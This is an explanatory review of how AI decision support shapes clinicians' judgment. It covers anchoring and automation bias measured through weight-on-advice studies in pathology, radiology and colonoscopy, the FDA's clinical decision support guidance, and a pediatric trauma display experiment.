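# How AI decision support shapes clinicians' judgment

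## What mixed-initiative decision support is and how its influence is measured

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician predictions, warnings or advice about a particular patient. The simplest programs check a prescription against known drug interactions. Others estimate the risk of cancer from a patient's age and symptoms, mark suspicious areas on an X-ray or, if they run on a large language model, discuss a whole case in ordinary prose. Developers usually report how accurate their software is, but accuracy doesn't measure how the output changes a doctor's thinking. That effect depends partly on when the output appears and in what form.

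A woman arrives at a hospital with pneumonia. Her doctor has to judge how likely she is to need intensive care within two days, and a program estimates the chance at 60%. The hospital can handle this prediction in at least four ways. It can show the prediction when the doctor opens the record, only after the doctor enters an estimate, or only if that estimate is far from 60%. Or it can keep the prediction hidden, because the hospital is still testing the program or because the program's designers do not trust it on patients like her. The patient and the prediction are the same in each case, but the doctor may settle on a different estimate and send her to a different ward.

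An AI-first workflow shows the doctor the prediction from the start, while a clinician-first workflow makes the doctor commit to an answer before seeing it. Software that can also interrupt or hold something back belongs to the wider class of mixed-initiative systems, in which either the person or the software can start, interrupt or redirect a step of the work.

### When software should act, ask or wait

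Much of the thinking about when software should intervene comes from outside medicine. In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Eric Horvitz set out twelve principles for combining automated help with programs that people operate by hand. He recommends restraint in several of them, advising designers to allow for uncertainty about what the user wants, time help to the user's attention, have the program ask when it is unsure, prefer a small correct service to an ambitious wrong one, and make bad guesses easy to dismiss.

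Horvitz's example was LookOut, an add-on to Microsoft's email program Outlook. LookOut scanned each message that the user opened and estimated the probability, p, that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment. The choice followed from expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability:

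expected utility of acting = p × (value of acting when the user wants help) + (1 − p) × (value of acting when the user does not)

Waiting and asking have formulas of the same form, and the best option is the one with the highest total. Suppose, using invented values, that acting is worth 1 if the user wants help and 0.6 if not, waiting is worth 0 and 1 in those two cases, and asking is worth 0.8 and 0.9. Waiting is then best when p, the probability that the user wants help, is below 0.11, asking is best between 0.11 and 0.6, and acting is best above 0.6. If the user is deep in other work, so that an unwanted action is worth only 0.2, the threshold for acting rises to 0.78.

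The scheme carries over to a hospital, but the effect of showing a window is harder to undo there. When LookOut guessed wrong, the user could close the unwanted calendar window. A doctor who closes a window showing 60% will still remember the number. Horvitz's formula could count that as a harm, but to put a value on it, a designer would have to know how far a displayed number shifts the judgment of a doctor who has seen it.

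### Giving an answer or criticizing a plan

A consultation program, the usual form of medical expert system, takes a description of the patient and returns a diagnosis or a treatment plan. In *Medical Plan-Analysis*, Miller (1983) objected that these programs in effect try to tell physicians how to practice medicine. He described a program called ATTENDING that instead commented on the physician's own plan for anesthetizing a patient and discussed its risks and the trade-offs between them.

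Gertner (1994), in *Critiquing*, argued at greater length for using critiques in TraumAID, a program for the early treatment of penetrating wounds to the chest and abdomen. Expert judges rated TraumAID's plans unacceptable in 4 of 97 cases, compared with 14 for the care that patients had actually received. But physicians tended to reject software that they saw as intrusive, slow or a challenge to their judgment, and in an emergency a full printed plan takes attention that the patient needs. A critiquing program can interrupt only when something is seriously wrong. Gertner also pointed out that physicians differ in training and resources, so there is seldom one correct way to manage a case, and a critiquing program can accept any of several good plans.

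A critiquing program that accepts a range of plans leaves the doctor's judgment largely intact, so it does little to make doctors agree with one another. A consultation program pushes them all toward the same answer. Even so, critiquing systems have changed practice more than programs that doctors must call up themselves, according to earlier research cited in *How to translate therapeutic recommendations in clinical practice guidelines into rules*. Critiquing dates from the era of rule-based software, but Everett, Bunning and colleagues drew on it when they built a diagnostic assistant from the language model GPT-4, as they report in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026).

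### Independence, consistency and two kinds of error

An independent judgment is a conclusion that a clinician reaches without knowing what the AI or another reader concluded. Consistency is the degree to which different clinicians, or one clinician at different times, reach the same conclusion on the same case. Psychologists call a lack of consistency noise. According to *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a 2025 scoping review, many medical judgments are impossible to verify because nobody can observe how the patient would have done on the other treatment. Researchers focus on agreement partly because they can measure it even where they cannot measure correctness.

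Anchoring is the tendency of a value or opinion seen early to pull a later judgment toward it. A doctor who sees the software's estimate of 60% first may stay near that number. Doctors can also anchor on their own estimates, so one who has just typed 40% may stay near it and give the software too little credit.

Automation bias means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) warns that it is a particular danger under time pressure and heavy workload, the conditions that lead hospitals to buy such software. The agency distinguishes it from confirmation bias, the habit of favoring information that fits what one already believes. The distinction matters when counting agreement between doctors and AI, because a doctor who accepts an output that matches a prior hunch has not changed their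 mind and may have stopped checking.

### Weight on advice

The most direct measure of influence needs three numbers: the doctor's first estimate, the advice, and the doctor's final estimate.

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the doctor of the woman with pneumonia first says 40%, then sees the program's 60% and settles on 48%. The weight on advice is (48 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.4, which means the doctor moved two fifths of the way to the program's estimate. A weight of 0 means the doctor ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the doctor adopted it.

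Pálfi, Arora and Kostopoulou (2022), in *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement*, used the measure on 157 British general practitioners. Each read 20 descriptions of imaginary patients, estimated the chance of colorectal cancer, saw a validated risk calculator's estimate, and then gave a second estimate. Doctors who wanted to keep their first figure had to retype it, so that they couldn't keep it just to save effort. The mean weight was 0.54, which is just over halfway to the calculator's estimate. In most earlier experiments, many of which used students and low-stakes questions, people moved less than halfway.

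Although the mean weight was 0.54, doctors seldom moved about halfway to the calculator's figure, and only 12% of the weights fell between 0.4 and 0.6. In 29% of answers they did not change their estimate, and in 27% they adopted the calculator's figure completely. An average weight can therefore describe a behavior that few of the doctors showed. The weight also depends on the source of the advice. In *An online randomised controlled trial of prognosticating imminent death*, clinicians who judged how soon patients with advanced cancer would die gave a mean weight of 0.44 to an algorithm and 0.31 to another clinician.

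The ratio is undefined when the first estimate equals the advice, which happened in 7% of the answers that Pálfi and her colleagues collected. It becomes erratic when the two are close. For example, a doctor who goes from 40 to 42 after advice of 41 scores 2, and researchers conventionally cut such scores back to 1. A more serious limit is that the ratio requires a first estimate, which an AI-first workflow doesn't produce. The measure is therefore unavailable where one would expect the AI's influence to be strongest. In those workflows, researchers have to compare groups of clinicians who saw the same output at different moments or not at all.

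### How shared advice can produce shared errors

If every doctor in a hospital shifts their judgments toward the same program's output, those judgments also become more alike, which hospitals often want. In *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (2026), agreement between readers rose from 0.26 without the software to 0.72 with it, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. But readers can agree on a mistake, and when the program misreads an image, everyone who uses it for that image sees the same error.

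Bellahsen-Harrar, Lubrano and colleagues (2025) found both effects in *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, a study in which eight pathologists read 115 slides of throat biopsies with and without a model. With the model, agreement between pairs of pathologists rose from 0.62 to 0.74 on the kappa scale, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the share of invasive cancers they caught rose from 83% to 89%. They still missed cancer in 35 of 312 assisted readings, and the model was also wrong in 19 of those. The 19 misses came from six cases, and in four of these, pathologists had found the cancer when they read without the model. A second opinion from a colleague using the same model would have given those patients little protection.

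*Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026) proposes that before adopting a model, hospitals measure how often it and their clinicians are wrong on the same cases. In its worked example, the clinician is wrong on 9.5% of cases and the model on 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong on 0.71% of cases (0.095 × 0.075). In the hypothetical audit, both are wrong on 1.5%, about twice as many, so the model is a weaker check than its accuracy suggests. Some shared errors arise without the model influencing the clinician, because some cases are hard for everybody, and even two clinicians who never confer can make the same mistake.

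For the same reason, people who get the same advice do not necessarily make more of the same errors. *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), an experiment on cancer diagnosis, scored the errors that participants had in common. The score was 47 without AI and 26 with AI help during the task. Presumably the participants without AI were getting the same cases wrong, and the AI was right about many of them.

Cenacchi, Cao and Richards (2025) write in *SimClinician* that mixed-initiative workflows promise greater consistency but "necessarily entangle model presentation with human judgment." They make this claim in a survey of earlier work and give no experiment to show that the entanglement is necessary.

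### What "necessarily" would have to mean

The claim that influence is inevitable combines three claims, each of which could be false: that a displayed output changes a clinician's judgment, that its timing and form affect how much, and that a clinician who knows the software could have displayed something also learns something when it displays nothing.

The best supported of these claims is that displayed outputs change clinicians' judgments on average. The judgments of general practitioners with the cancer calculator shifted by about 10 percentage points on average. In *Do as AI say* (2021), physicians at every level of expertise often failed to dismiss inaccurate advice, whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human colleague. The claim does not hold for every decision, since 29% of answers did not change.

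*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) directly tested the effect of timing with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output together with the image, and eight saw it only after recording provisional answers. When the AI flagged a finding, the AI-first group reported it 71% of the time and the clinician-first group 65%. After seeing the AI's output, the clinician-first group changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI had disagreed. The AI-first readers also agreed more with one another (a kappa of 0.55 against 0.49). With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are uncertain, but they are all consistent with the AI having more influence when clinicians see its output from the start.

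In the same experiment, a red flag appeared whenever the AI's confidence reached 60%, and the radiologists could also see the confidence figure. In the AI-first group, radiologists mentioned findings just above the threshold (60 to 65%) in 48% of readings and findings just below it (55 to 59%) in 20%. The gap was smaller in the clinician-first group (40% versus 25%). A few points of confidence can hardly account for the difference between 48% and 20%, so most of it must come from the flag.

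If a program interrupts only when it detects an error, its silence is evidence that a plan is sound, however doctors actually react to it. Suppose the program catches 70% of wrong plans and wrongly interrupts 10% of sound ones, and a doctor enters a plan they are 80% sure of. Of every 100 such plans, 80 are sound, and 72 of those draw no interruption. The other 20 are wrong, and 6 of those draw none. If the program stays silent, the doctor can therefore be 72/78, or 92%, sure of the plan, but only a doctor who knows what the program does can draw this inference.

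This reassurance can also be false. If the patient has a rare disease on which the program catches only 10% of wrong plans, its silence carries no information, and the doctor should remain 80% sure. A doctor who does not know about this weakness will feel 92% sure anyway. These figures don't show how strongly clinicians actually respond to silence, which has to be measured.

### Influence and harm

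None of these measures distinguishes good influence from bad. The doctor who went from 40% to 48% has a weight on advice of 0.4 whether the change made the estimate better or worse. The doctor's error shrank from 20 points to 12 if the best possible estimate was 60%, but grew from 10 points to 18 if it was 30%. Decision support is meant to move people toward correct advice, so influence is not a fault in itself. Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) reviewed 45 studies in *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* and recommend aiming for "appropriate trust", meaning reliance on the AI only when its advice warrants it. They also found that explanations, a common remedy, can raise trust in wrong recommendations.

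To find harm from AI advice, researchers have to know the right answer and count the cases of good and bad advice separately. A randomized trial by Qazi and colleagues, which Amoei and colleagues cite, did this with physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. Incorrect recommendations from a language model still lowered their accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points.

Fogliato and colleagues also separated results by whether the AI was right, for the findings on which they expected radiologists to agree most. When the AI was right, the AI-first group was 96% accurate and the clinician-first group 94%. When it was wrong, the AI-first group was 62% accurate and the clinician-first group 66%. The margins of error are wide, but taken at face value, the four-point loss is twice the two-point gain, so showing the AI's output first would improve overall accuracy only if the model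 is right on more than two-thirds of findings.

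## Pathologists shown a computer estimate: how far judgment moves

Before a laboratory runs a genetic test on a tumor, a pathologist estimates what share of the cells in the tissue sample are cancerous. If the estimate is too high, the laboratory may test a sample with too little tumor DNA for the test to work, miss a mutation and misdirect the patient's treatment. Counting every cell takes too long for routine work, so pathologists judge by eye, and they often disagree. The task suits a study of how a computer estimate influences judgment because researchers can check the pathologist's number against a full count.

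Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, gave 20 images of breast and colorectal tissue to 28 people who work in pathology. All but three were qualified pathologists, and more than half had over 15 years of experience. They first estimated the percentage of tumor cells in each image without the software. Two weeks later they estimated the same images again, with the software's estimate on the screen and marks on the cells it had detected. In both rounds, half of the images came with a ten-second countdown. The software was a working model, and the researchers did not plant its errors. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

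### Two ways to put a number on the shift

Weight on advice can fall below 0 or rise above 1, so Rosbach and her colleagues used a variant that always lies between the two:

reliance = distance moved / (distance moved + distance still left to the advice)

The average was 0.51, but the variant ignores the direction of movement. A pathologist who first says 40%, sees the software's estimate of 60% and ends at 20% has moved 20 points and is now 40 points from that estimate. The score is 20/(20 + 40), or 0.33. A colleague who moves from 40% to about 47% gets the same score, even though only the colleague moved toward the software's estimate.

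To keep the direction, the researchers also fitted a regression, a formula that predicts each final estimate from the two earlier numbers:

final estimate = constant + 0.55 × own first estimate + 0.44 × software's estimate

The model also adjusts for each participant's tendency to estimate a little high or low overall. For a first estimate of 40 and a software estimate of 60, the two weighted terms are 22 and 26.4, so the prediction is about 48 before adding the constant. The paper does not give the constant for this model, but it was about 1 and 2 points in two models that the researchers fitted to parts of the same data.

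On this reading, the pathologists gave the software's estimate almost as much weight as their own. That is not obviously too much, because giving advice half the weight is sensible when it is about as good as one's own estimate and independent of it. Rosbach and colleagues cite earlier research in which people typically moved only about 30% of the way toward the advice.

The 0.55 and the 0.44 are harder to interpret than the weights from the British general practitioners in Pálfi's experiment, because the pathologists' two rounds were two weeks apart. The general practitioners adjusted a figure they had just written down. The pathologists looked at the images afresh, with the software's number already in view, and few can have remembered their first answer about a particular image. The 0.55 is therefore unlikely to reflect attachment to that answer. It is mostly because a person who looks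 twice at the same tissue tends to see similar things.

### How much of the 0.44 is influence

The 0.44 has a similar problem. The pathologist and the software are both estimating the same true percentage, so their numbers would be related even if the pathologist never saw the software's. If a pathologist first says 40 and the software says 60, the first estimate was probably somewhat low, and a second would tend to be higher whether or not the pathologist saw the 60.

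Some invented figures show how large this effect could be. Suppose the true percentages average 50 across the images, with a standard deviation of 25 points. Pathologists read each image twice without seeing the software's estimates, and each reading has an error with a standard deviation of 15 points. The software's errors have the same standard deviation, and all the errors are independent. A regression of the second reading on the first reading and the software's estimate would give each a weight of 0.42. If the first reading was 40 and the software's estimate was 60, the second reading would average 50. The software would appear to have moved the pathologists halfway to its estimate, even though they never saw it.

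Those assumptions favor the skeptic too much, because people repeat their mistakes. For example, tumor cells are often larger than the cells around them, so a pathologist who judges by area when the task is to judge by number will overestimate both times. If two-thirds of the variance in a pathologist's errors recurs at every look, the weight that pathologists would appear to give software they never saw falls from 0.42 to 0.14. The real share of recurring variance is unknown, because the experiment had no group that looked twice without the software.

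Some of the 0.44 very likely still reflects the software's influence, because the pathologists were more accurate with it. Without a countdown, their average error fell from 13.6 percentage points when they worked alone to 11.7 with the software. With a countdown, it fell from 15.3 to 12.2. A second look should not reduce the average error by itself, unless the first round served as practice, so the software's estimates most likely moved the pathologists' own estimates closer to the correct values.

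The researchers also sorted the estimates by the quality of the advice. The software's estimate had a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the truth than the pathologist's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. They conclude that pathologists discounted poor advice but could not disregard it. But the sorting produces part of this difference. An accurate second estimate will tend to be near whichever earlier estimate was closer to the truth, so the gap is weak evidence that the pathologists could tell good advice from bad.

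Random assignment avoids this difficulty. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarizes a trial in which Qazi and colleagues randomly assigned 44 AI-trained physicians to have access to either error-free suggestions or suggestions with planted errors. Consulting the suggestions was optional, and about 70% of the physicians did so. Because the two groups differed only in the quality of the advice, the lower scores in the second group were an effect of that advice. The pathology experiment measures how far people move in finer detail, but it cannot separate cause from coincidence as clearly.

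### Correct judgments overturned

Small shifts in a percentage matter most near a cutoff. One common method of DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumor cells, so Rosbach and her colleagues counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the same side of 25% as the true value. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the pathologist switched to the software's side of the cutoff. The switch corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and made a correct unassisted estimate wrong in the other 38.

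Those 38 of the 560 estimates make up the paper's 7% rate of automation bias, which is within the 6% to 11% range that an earlier review found across medical specialties. But the 560 include all the estimates for which the software was right, where an error of this kind was impossible. The share overturned must be higher among the cases where the pathologist was right and the software was wrong.

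The software reduced the average error in percentage points, but of the changes it prompted across the 25% line, 38 were for the worse and 29 for the better. This could happen if the software improved many estimates that were far from the cutoff. For a laboratory that uses the estimate only to decide whether to run the test, the changes across the line would matter more than the average error.

Some of the 38 might have happened anyway, since a pathologist who says 27% one week may say 23% two weeks later. *Reply to: False conflict and false confirmation errors* (2024) describes a set of diagnoses in which physicians abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one in 3.9% of cases even though the AI had also been correct, so wrong advice cannot explain those changes. The letter suggests that unrealistic explanations from the AI may have caused them, but ordinary wavering would produce the same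 pattern. Because those physicians were doing a different task, we can't simply subtract 3.9 from 7.

### Time pressure and confidence

The countdown did not make overturned judgments more common, with 19 in each condition. The resulting errors were larger with the countdown, averaging 27.8 points from the truth compared with 19.4 without it. But both groups were small and their errors varied widely, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

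The pathologists seemed to rely more on the software when they had only ten seconds. The weight of its estimate in the regression rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of their own first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. Average reliance on the other measure rose from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers think hurried people save effort by accepting the software's estimate. But the results could also arise because hurried estimates are less accurate, as the first round showed, and a less reliable first estimate predicts the final one less well whatever the software does. A countdown on each image also only roughly imitates the pressure in a hospital, which comes from the pile of specimens still waiting.

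Pathologists who felt surer of an estimate when working alone relied on the software slightly less, by 0.03 for each point on a five-point confidence scale, while those who felt surer when working with it relied on it more, by 0.08 a point. The latter may have felt surer because their estimates ended up close to the software's, rather than relying on it more because they felt sure. Such agreement could also explain why average confidence rose from 3.3 to 3.6 with the software, whether or not the software was right.

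### Whether experience protects

Reliance also fell with experience, by 0.06 for each step up through four bands, from under 5 years to over 15. The total drop from the lowest band to the highest was therefore 0.18, although the lowest band had only two participants. Part of the decline may occur because more experienced pathologists' estimates vary less from one look to the next, which would make them appear to move less.

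An older experiment found a much larger effect of experience. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists graded breast X-rays on the standard scale of suspicion for cancer. Each image came with a grade supposedly from an AI, but the researchers had chosen these grades and made some of them wrong. When the supplied grade was right, radiologists at every level of experience gave the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were correct 19.8% of the time, moderately experienced ones 24.8% and very experienced ones 45.5%.

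Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, studied the question with a commercial program that looks for aneurysms (weak bulges in the arteries of the brain). Nine radiologists read 20 brain scans twice, at least four weeks apart, once with the program and once without. Each session mixed aided and unaided scans, whereas in the pathology experiment the aided reading always came second. On ten of the scans, the program had marked something harmless, such as a looping vessel, as an aneurysm.

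The three least experienced radiologists, all in their first year of brain imaging, rated those harmless spots as certainly normal in 19 of 30 readings without the program and in 7 of 30 with it. The count fell from 18 to 14 for three board-certified radiologists and stayed at 19 for three senior specialists. With the program, the beginners also recommended a follow-up MRI scan for these spots 21 times, up from 9 without it.

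The beginners also gained the most from the program. They found 69% of the real aneurysms without it and all of them with it, while the two senior groups already found nearly all of them unaided. A hospital that withheld the program from its least experienced staff to protect them from false alarms would also lose the program's largest benefit. With three people in each group, one unusually cautious or trusting reader could change the results, and the researchers had shown everyone five correct detections beforehand to build trust.

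False alarms matter here because aneurysms are rare. Kim and colleagues assume that 2% of people scanned have one, and that a program detects 91.2% of these and correctly clears 83.5% of everyone else. Of 1,000 people scanned, it would then flag about 18 who have an aneurysm and 162 who do not. Most flags in a radiologist's ordinary work would therefore be wrong, whereas the experiment used ten scans of each kind. Seeing many false alarms might teach radiologists to discount them, but a short reading test can't show whether it does.

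Experience may also help radiologists hold to their own opinions without preventing extra scans. Two of the radiologists said they would feel compelled to follow up on a finding that the program had flagged, even when they doubted it, because of how a court might later judge their decision. A clinician who rates a vessel as normal may therefore still order the MRI, and rating scales would not show this because they record only what the clinician believes.

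Among the throat pathologists studied by Bellahsen-Harrar and colleagues, specialization seemed to reduce the harm from mistakes more than it prevented them. One head and neck specialist reviewed a cancer that the model had graded as a milder abnormality and chose a higher grade. That grade was still wrong, but it was closer to the truth and less likely to leave the patient untreated. The model had given low confidence scores to all six cases behind the shared misses.

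### Whether the influence wears off

In all of these experiments, the clinicians made their judgments without learning how the patients fared. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested whether the influence of bad advice fades once doctors see it fail. The study recruited 223 people who said they were physicians through an online survey platform. Each treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had supposedly classified half of the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as having low sensitivity. The physician chose whether to give each patient the drug and immediately saw whether the patient recovered.

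The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients in each group recovered with the drug and 20% without it. The physicians gave it to 89% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 56% of the others. Afterwards they rated its effectiveness for each group from 0 to 100. The correct rating for both groups was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. The average ratings were 69.5 for the group labeled highly sensitive and 51 for the other.

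In the second experiment, with 118 physicians, the drug had no effect. Seventy percent of patients recovered with or without it, so the correct effectiveness rating was 0. The physicians still treated 78% of the patients labeled highly sensitive and 37% of the rest. They rated the drug's effectiveness at 67.6 for the first group and 47.2 for the second.

Part of the explanation is that the labels shaped the evidence the physicians collected. A physician who treats 89% of the thirty highly sensitive patients leaves only about three untreated, too few to show how such patients do without the drug. The ratings for that group, 69.5 and 67.6, are close to the 70% recovery rate among treated patients. The physicians may have reported how often treated patients recovered, which is a poor guide to the drug's effect when people also recover on their own.

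This cannot be the full explanation, because the treated and untreated patients labeled as having low sensitivity could be compared fairly. In the second experiment, the average physician treated about 11 of these patients, of whom about 8 recovered, and left 19 untreated, of whom about 13 recovered. The recovery rates were almost identical, yet the average rating for the group was still 47.

The AI's labels can explain only part of that 47, namely the difference between the two groups, which was about 19 points in the first experiment and 20 in the second. People often credit a useless treatment when recovery is common, even without AI. Vinas and colleagues had no group that worked without labels and none that received the same labels from a human colleague, so they cannot tell whether it mattered that the labels came from a machine. In the first experiment, physicians who thought the AI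 more reliable did not follow its labels more closely than the others did.

The researchers also discuss a more charitable reading. The disease and the drug were imaginary, so the physicians had none of their usual knowledge to weigh against the classification, and medical training teaches doctors to follow established protocols unless they have a strong reason not to. Deferring to the label was reasonable for the first few patients, but less so after 60. The physicians gave their ratings only once, at the end, so it is unclear whether the labels' influence weakened along the way. One sitting with immediate and complete feedback was not enough to remove that influence, and most clinicians get slower and less complete feedback.

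Months of using AI may also worsen a doctor's unaided judgment. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect among Polish doctors who perform colonoscopies, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Sánchez (2026) reports in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, that this share fell from 28.4% to 22.4% in examinations without AI after the doctors began using AI routinely.

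A fall of six points, or about a fifth, would be serious if AI caused it. The doctors might have come to rely on the software to spot growths and searched less carefully when it was off. But a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas to find, for instance because doctors used the AI for higher-risk patients and examined the others without it. Workloads or staff may also have changed. Sánchez treats the result as a signal that needs testing, since it comes from one study open to such confounding. A stronger test would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then compare how both groups perform with the software off.

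The evidence favors the software while it is running. In a randomized trial of 685 patients, which Sánchez also reviews, doctors found an adenoma in 54.8% of examinations with the software and 40.4% without it. A loss of unaided skill would matter mainly when the system fails or misses a growth, or when a doctor moves to a hospital that doesn't have it.

It would also matter for any workflow that uses the clinician's own first answer to check the AI. A doctor who records an estimate before seeing the AI's is not influenced by that particular output, but months of assistance may have changed how carefully the doctor looks. If so, the estimate is not fully independent of the AI, and comparing the doctor's answers before and after the advice will not reveal this.

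## Showing the evidence behind an answer: trauma and sepsis care

If a program shows why it reached an answer, a clinician can in principle check the reasons against the patient and reject the answer if they don't fit. The clinician would then know the AI's conclusion and still think independently. US law relies on a version of this idea. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision support from regulation as a medical device if clinicians can review the basis of its recommendations for themselves.

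### The independent-review test

*Clinical Decision Support Software* (revised January 2026) explains how the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, applies the exemption. Exempt software must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms and single test results, not images or continuous signals. It must support a health professional's decision without replacing or directing it. Its developer must also intend it to let the professional "independently review the basis" for its recommendations, so that the professional does not rely primarily on them.

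To meet that last condition, the FDA recommends that developers explain in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, and how they built and tested it. The output should also show the relevant facts about the patient and point out missing data. One of the agency's examples is a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram, using the radiologist's written findings and the rest of the patient's record. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases, but it does not meet the condition, partly because the doctor cannot see which facts about the patient influenced the suggestion.

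Under the rule on images, programs that count tumor cells or look for aneurysms are devices, no matter how well they show the evidence behind their answers. Developers can still sell them but have to meet the FDA's requirements for devices.

The FDA also does not exempt software for urgent decisions, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. It does not intend to enforce device rules against a program that estimates the risk of future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to regulate the same program if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. An alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is a device for the same reason. The law firm Covington notes in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that the FDA's revision moved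 the limit on urgent decisions from one criterion to another without changing its overall approach. The FDA still hasn't defined when a decision is time-critical.

Like AHRQ, the FDA argues that time pressure makes automation bias worse, citing only a 2004 paper from an aeronautics conference. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes two later experiments that complicate this argument, although neither used clinicians. Extra time helped people move away from wrong predictions when they saw the AI's prediction at the start, but it made them more willing to accept the AI's recommendation when they answered first. Time pressure may therefore make people more likely to keep whichever answer came first, including their own.

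The legal test is also weaker than its wording suggests. Clinicians have usually seen the recommendation before they review the reasons for it, so anchoring can affect their review. The test covers what the developer intends and what the software makes available. The FDA says some developers may need to run usability tests, but it sets no limit on how often clinicians may follow wrong advice.

According to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026), an FDA discussion paper from August 2026 raises the possibility of a different, "competency-based approach" for generative AI, similar to how doctors are evaluated. The paper is not guidance, and it concerns software that already counts as a device.

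### Two displays for an emergency

Mastrianni and her colleagues studied the kind of urgent decision that the FDA leaves outside the exemption. When a badly injured child arrives at a trauma center, team leaders have minutes to decide whether the child needs a blood transfusion or brain surgery. They often work from what paramedics and colleagues call out, while the child's condition is changing.

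The researchers first surveyed 19 physicians at Children's National Hospital in Washington about what such software should display. Seventeen wanted a recommended treatment, 15 wanted the probability that the patient would need it, and 15 wanted the patient information behind the prediction. Only three wanted to know how the developers had built the model, and only three wanted to know how well it performed. The FDA asks developers to supply both so that clinicians can judge a recommendation for themselves. A survey at one hospital can't show that doctors would ignore this information, and they might want it when choosing software but not during an emergency.

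The researchers then designed two displays. One collected the patient's vital signs and relevant injuries as the team reported them, highlighted abnormal values and showed whether the vital signs were changing. The other did the same and, once the report was complete, added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each of the two treatments.

In the experiment, 35 surgeons, physicians and other trauma providers from six health systems worked online through 12 cases based on real patients. For each case, they listened to a report of about 90 seconds and had 30 seconds more to finish their answers. Each participant saw three cases without AI, three with the information display and six with the display plus recommendations. The researchers simulated the AI to control its errors. Of the 12 recommendations each participant was due to see, three were wrong, all on borderline decisions. Participants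 knew that the system could make mistakes but not how often.

The researchers analyzed 816 decisions after excluding one participant who had technical problems. The odds of a correct decision (right answers divided by wrong ones) were 1.8 times as high with recommendations as with no AI, with a margin of error from 1.2 to 2.7. With the information display alone, they were 1.26 times as high, with a margin from 0.79 to 1.98. That range includes both no benefit and nearly doubled odds, so the result does not show that evidence alone is useless. The difference between the two displays could also have been due to chance, so the experiment did not establish that adding a recommendation is better than showing the information alone.

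The timing of the answers makes the benefit harder to explain. The table shows the share of answers that were correct, grouped by when the participant settled on them.

| Display | Settled during the spoken report | Settled after it |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 55% |
| Information only | 55% | 65% |
| Information, then recommendation | 64% | 68% |

The two AI displays worked in the same way until the spoken report ended. Yet participants who were due to receive a recommendation were right in 64% of the answers they settled on before it appeared, compared with 55% for the information display. The recommendation cannot have improved those earlier answers. Part of the gap arises because a wrong answer that someone later corrected is counted with the later answers, so it doesn't lower the earlier figure. But participants made only 16 such corrections after seeing a recommendation, in 408 decisions.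 The rest of the gap may be due to chance or a difference between the cases, and either would mean that the recommendations deserve less credit than the overall result suggests.

Neither display made participants slower or faster. In about half of the decisions, they chose an initial answer before hearing any findings from the physical examination. In about a third of the decisions that were supposed to include a recommendation, they answered and moved on before it appeared. A display can do little to help clinicians review the evidence if they decide before they have all of it.

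### Who followed the wrong advice

How often participants changed their answers is a closer measure of their reliance on the system. In 66 decisions, the participant had already chosen a wrong answer when a correct recommendation appeared. Participants switched to the right answer in 15 of these and kept the wrong one in 51. In another 31 decisions, the participant had a right answer when a wrong recommendation appeared, and abandoned it only twice.

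Participants who had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared were more likely to follow it, and did so in six of twelve decisions. Everyone had the same patient information on the screen, so committing to an answer earlier may have protected the others. But the numbers are small, and the decisions still open may have been the difficult ones.

Mastrianni and colleagues compare the late recommendations to cognitive forcing, an interface step that makes the user think or commit before accepting advice. One emergency physician said that a conflicting recommendation was useful even when it was wrong, because it made the physician stop and think. Consistent with this, the researchers found no sign that participants did worse when the recommendation was wrong, after adjusting for how difficult the decisions were. But only 102 decisions were meant to include a wrong recommendation,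 and participants skipped 31 of those recommendations, so the researchers could have missed a moderate harm.

Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Some worried that going against the AI could cause distrust within the team or count against them in court. They had fewer worries about the information display, which one surgical resident expected to be "pretty objective".

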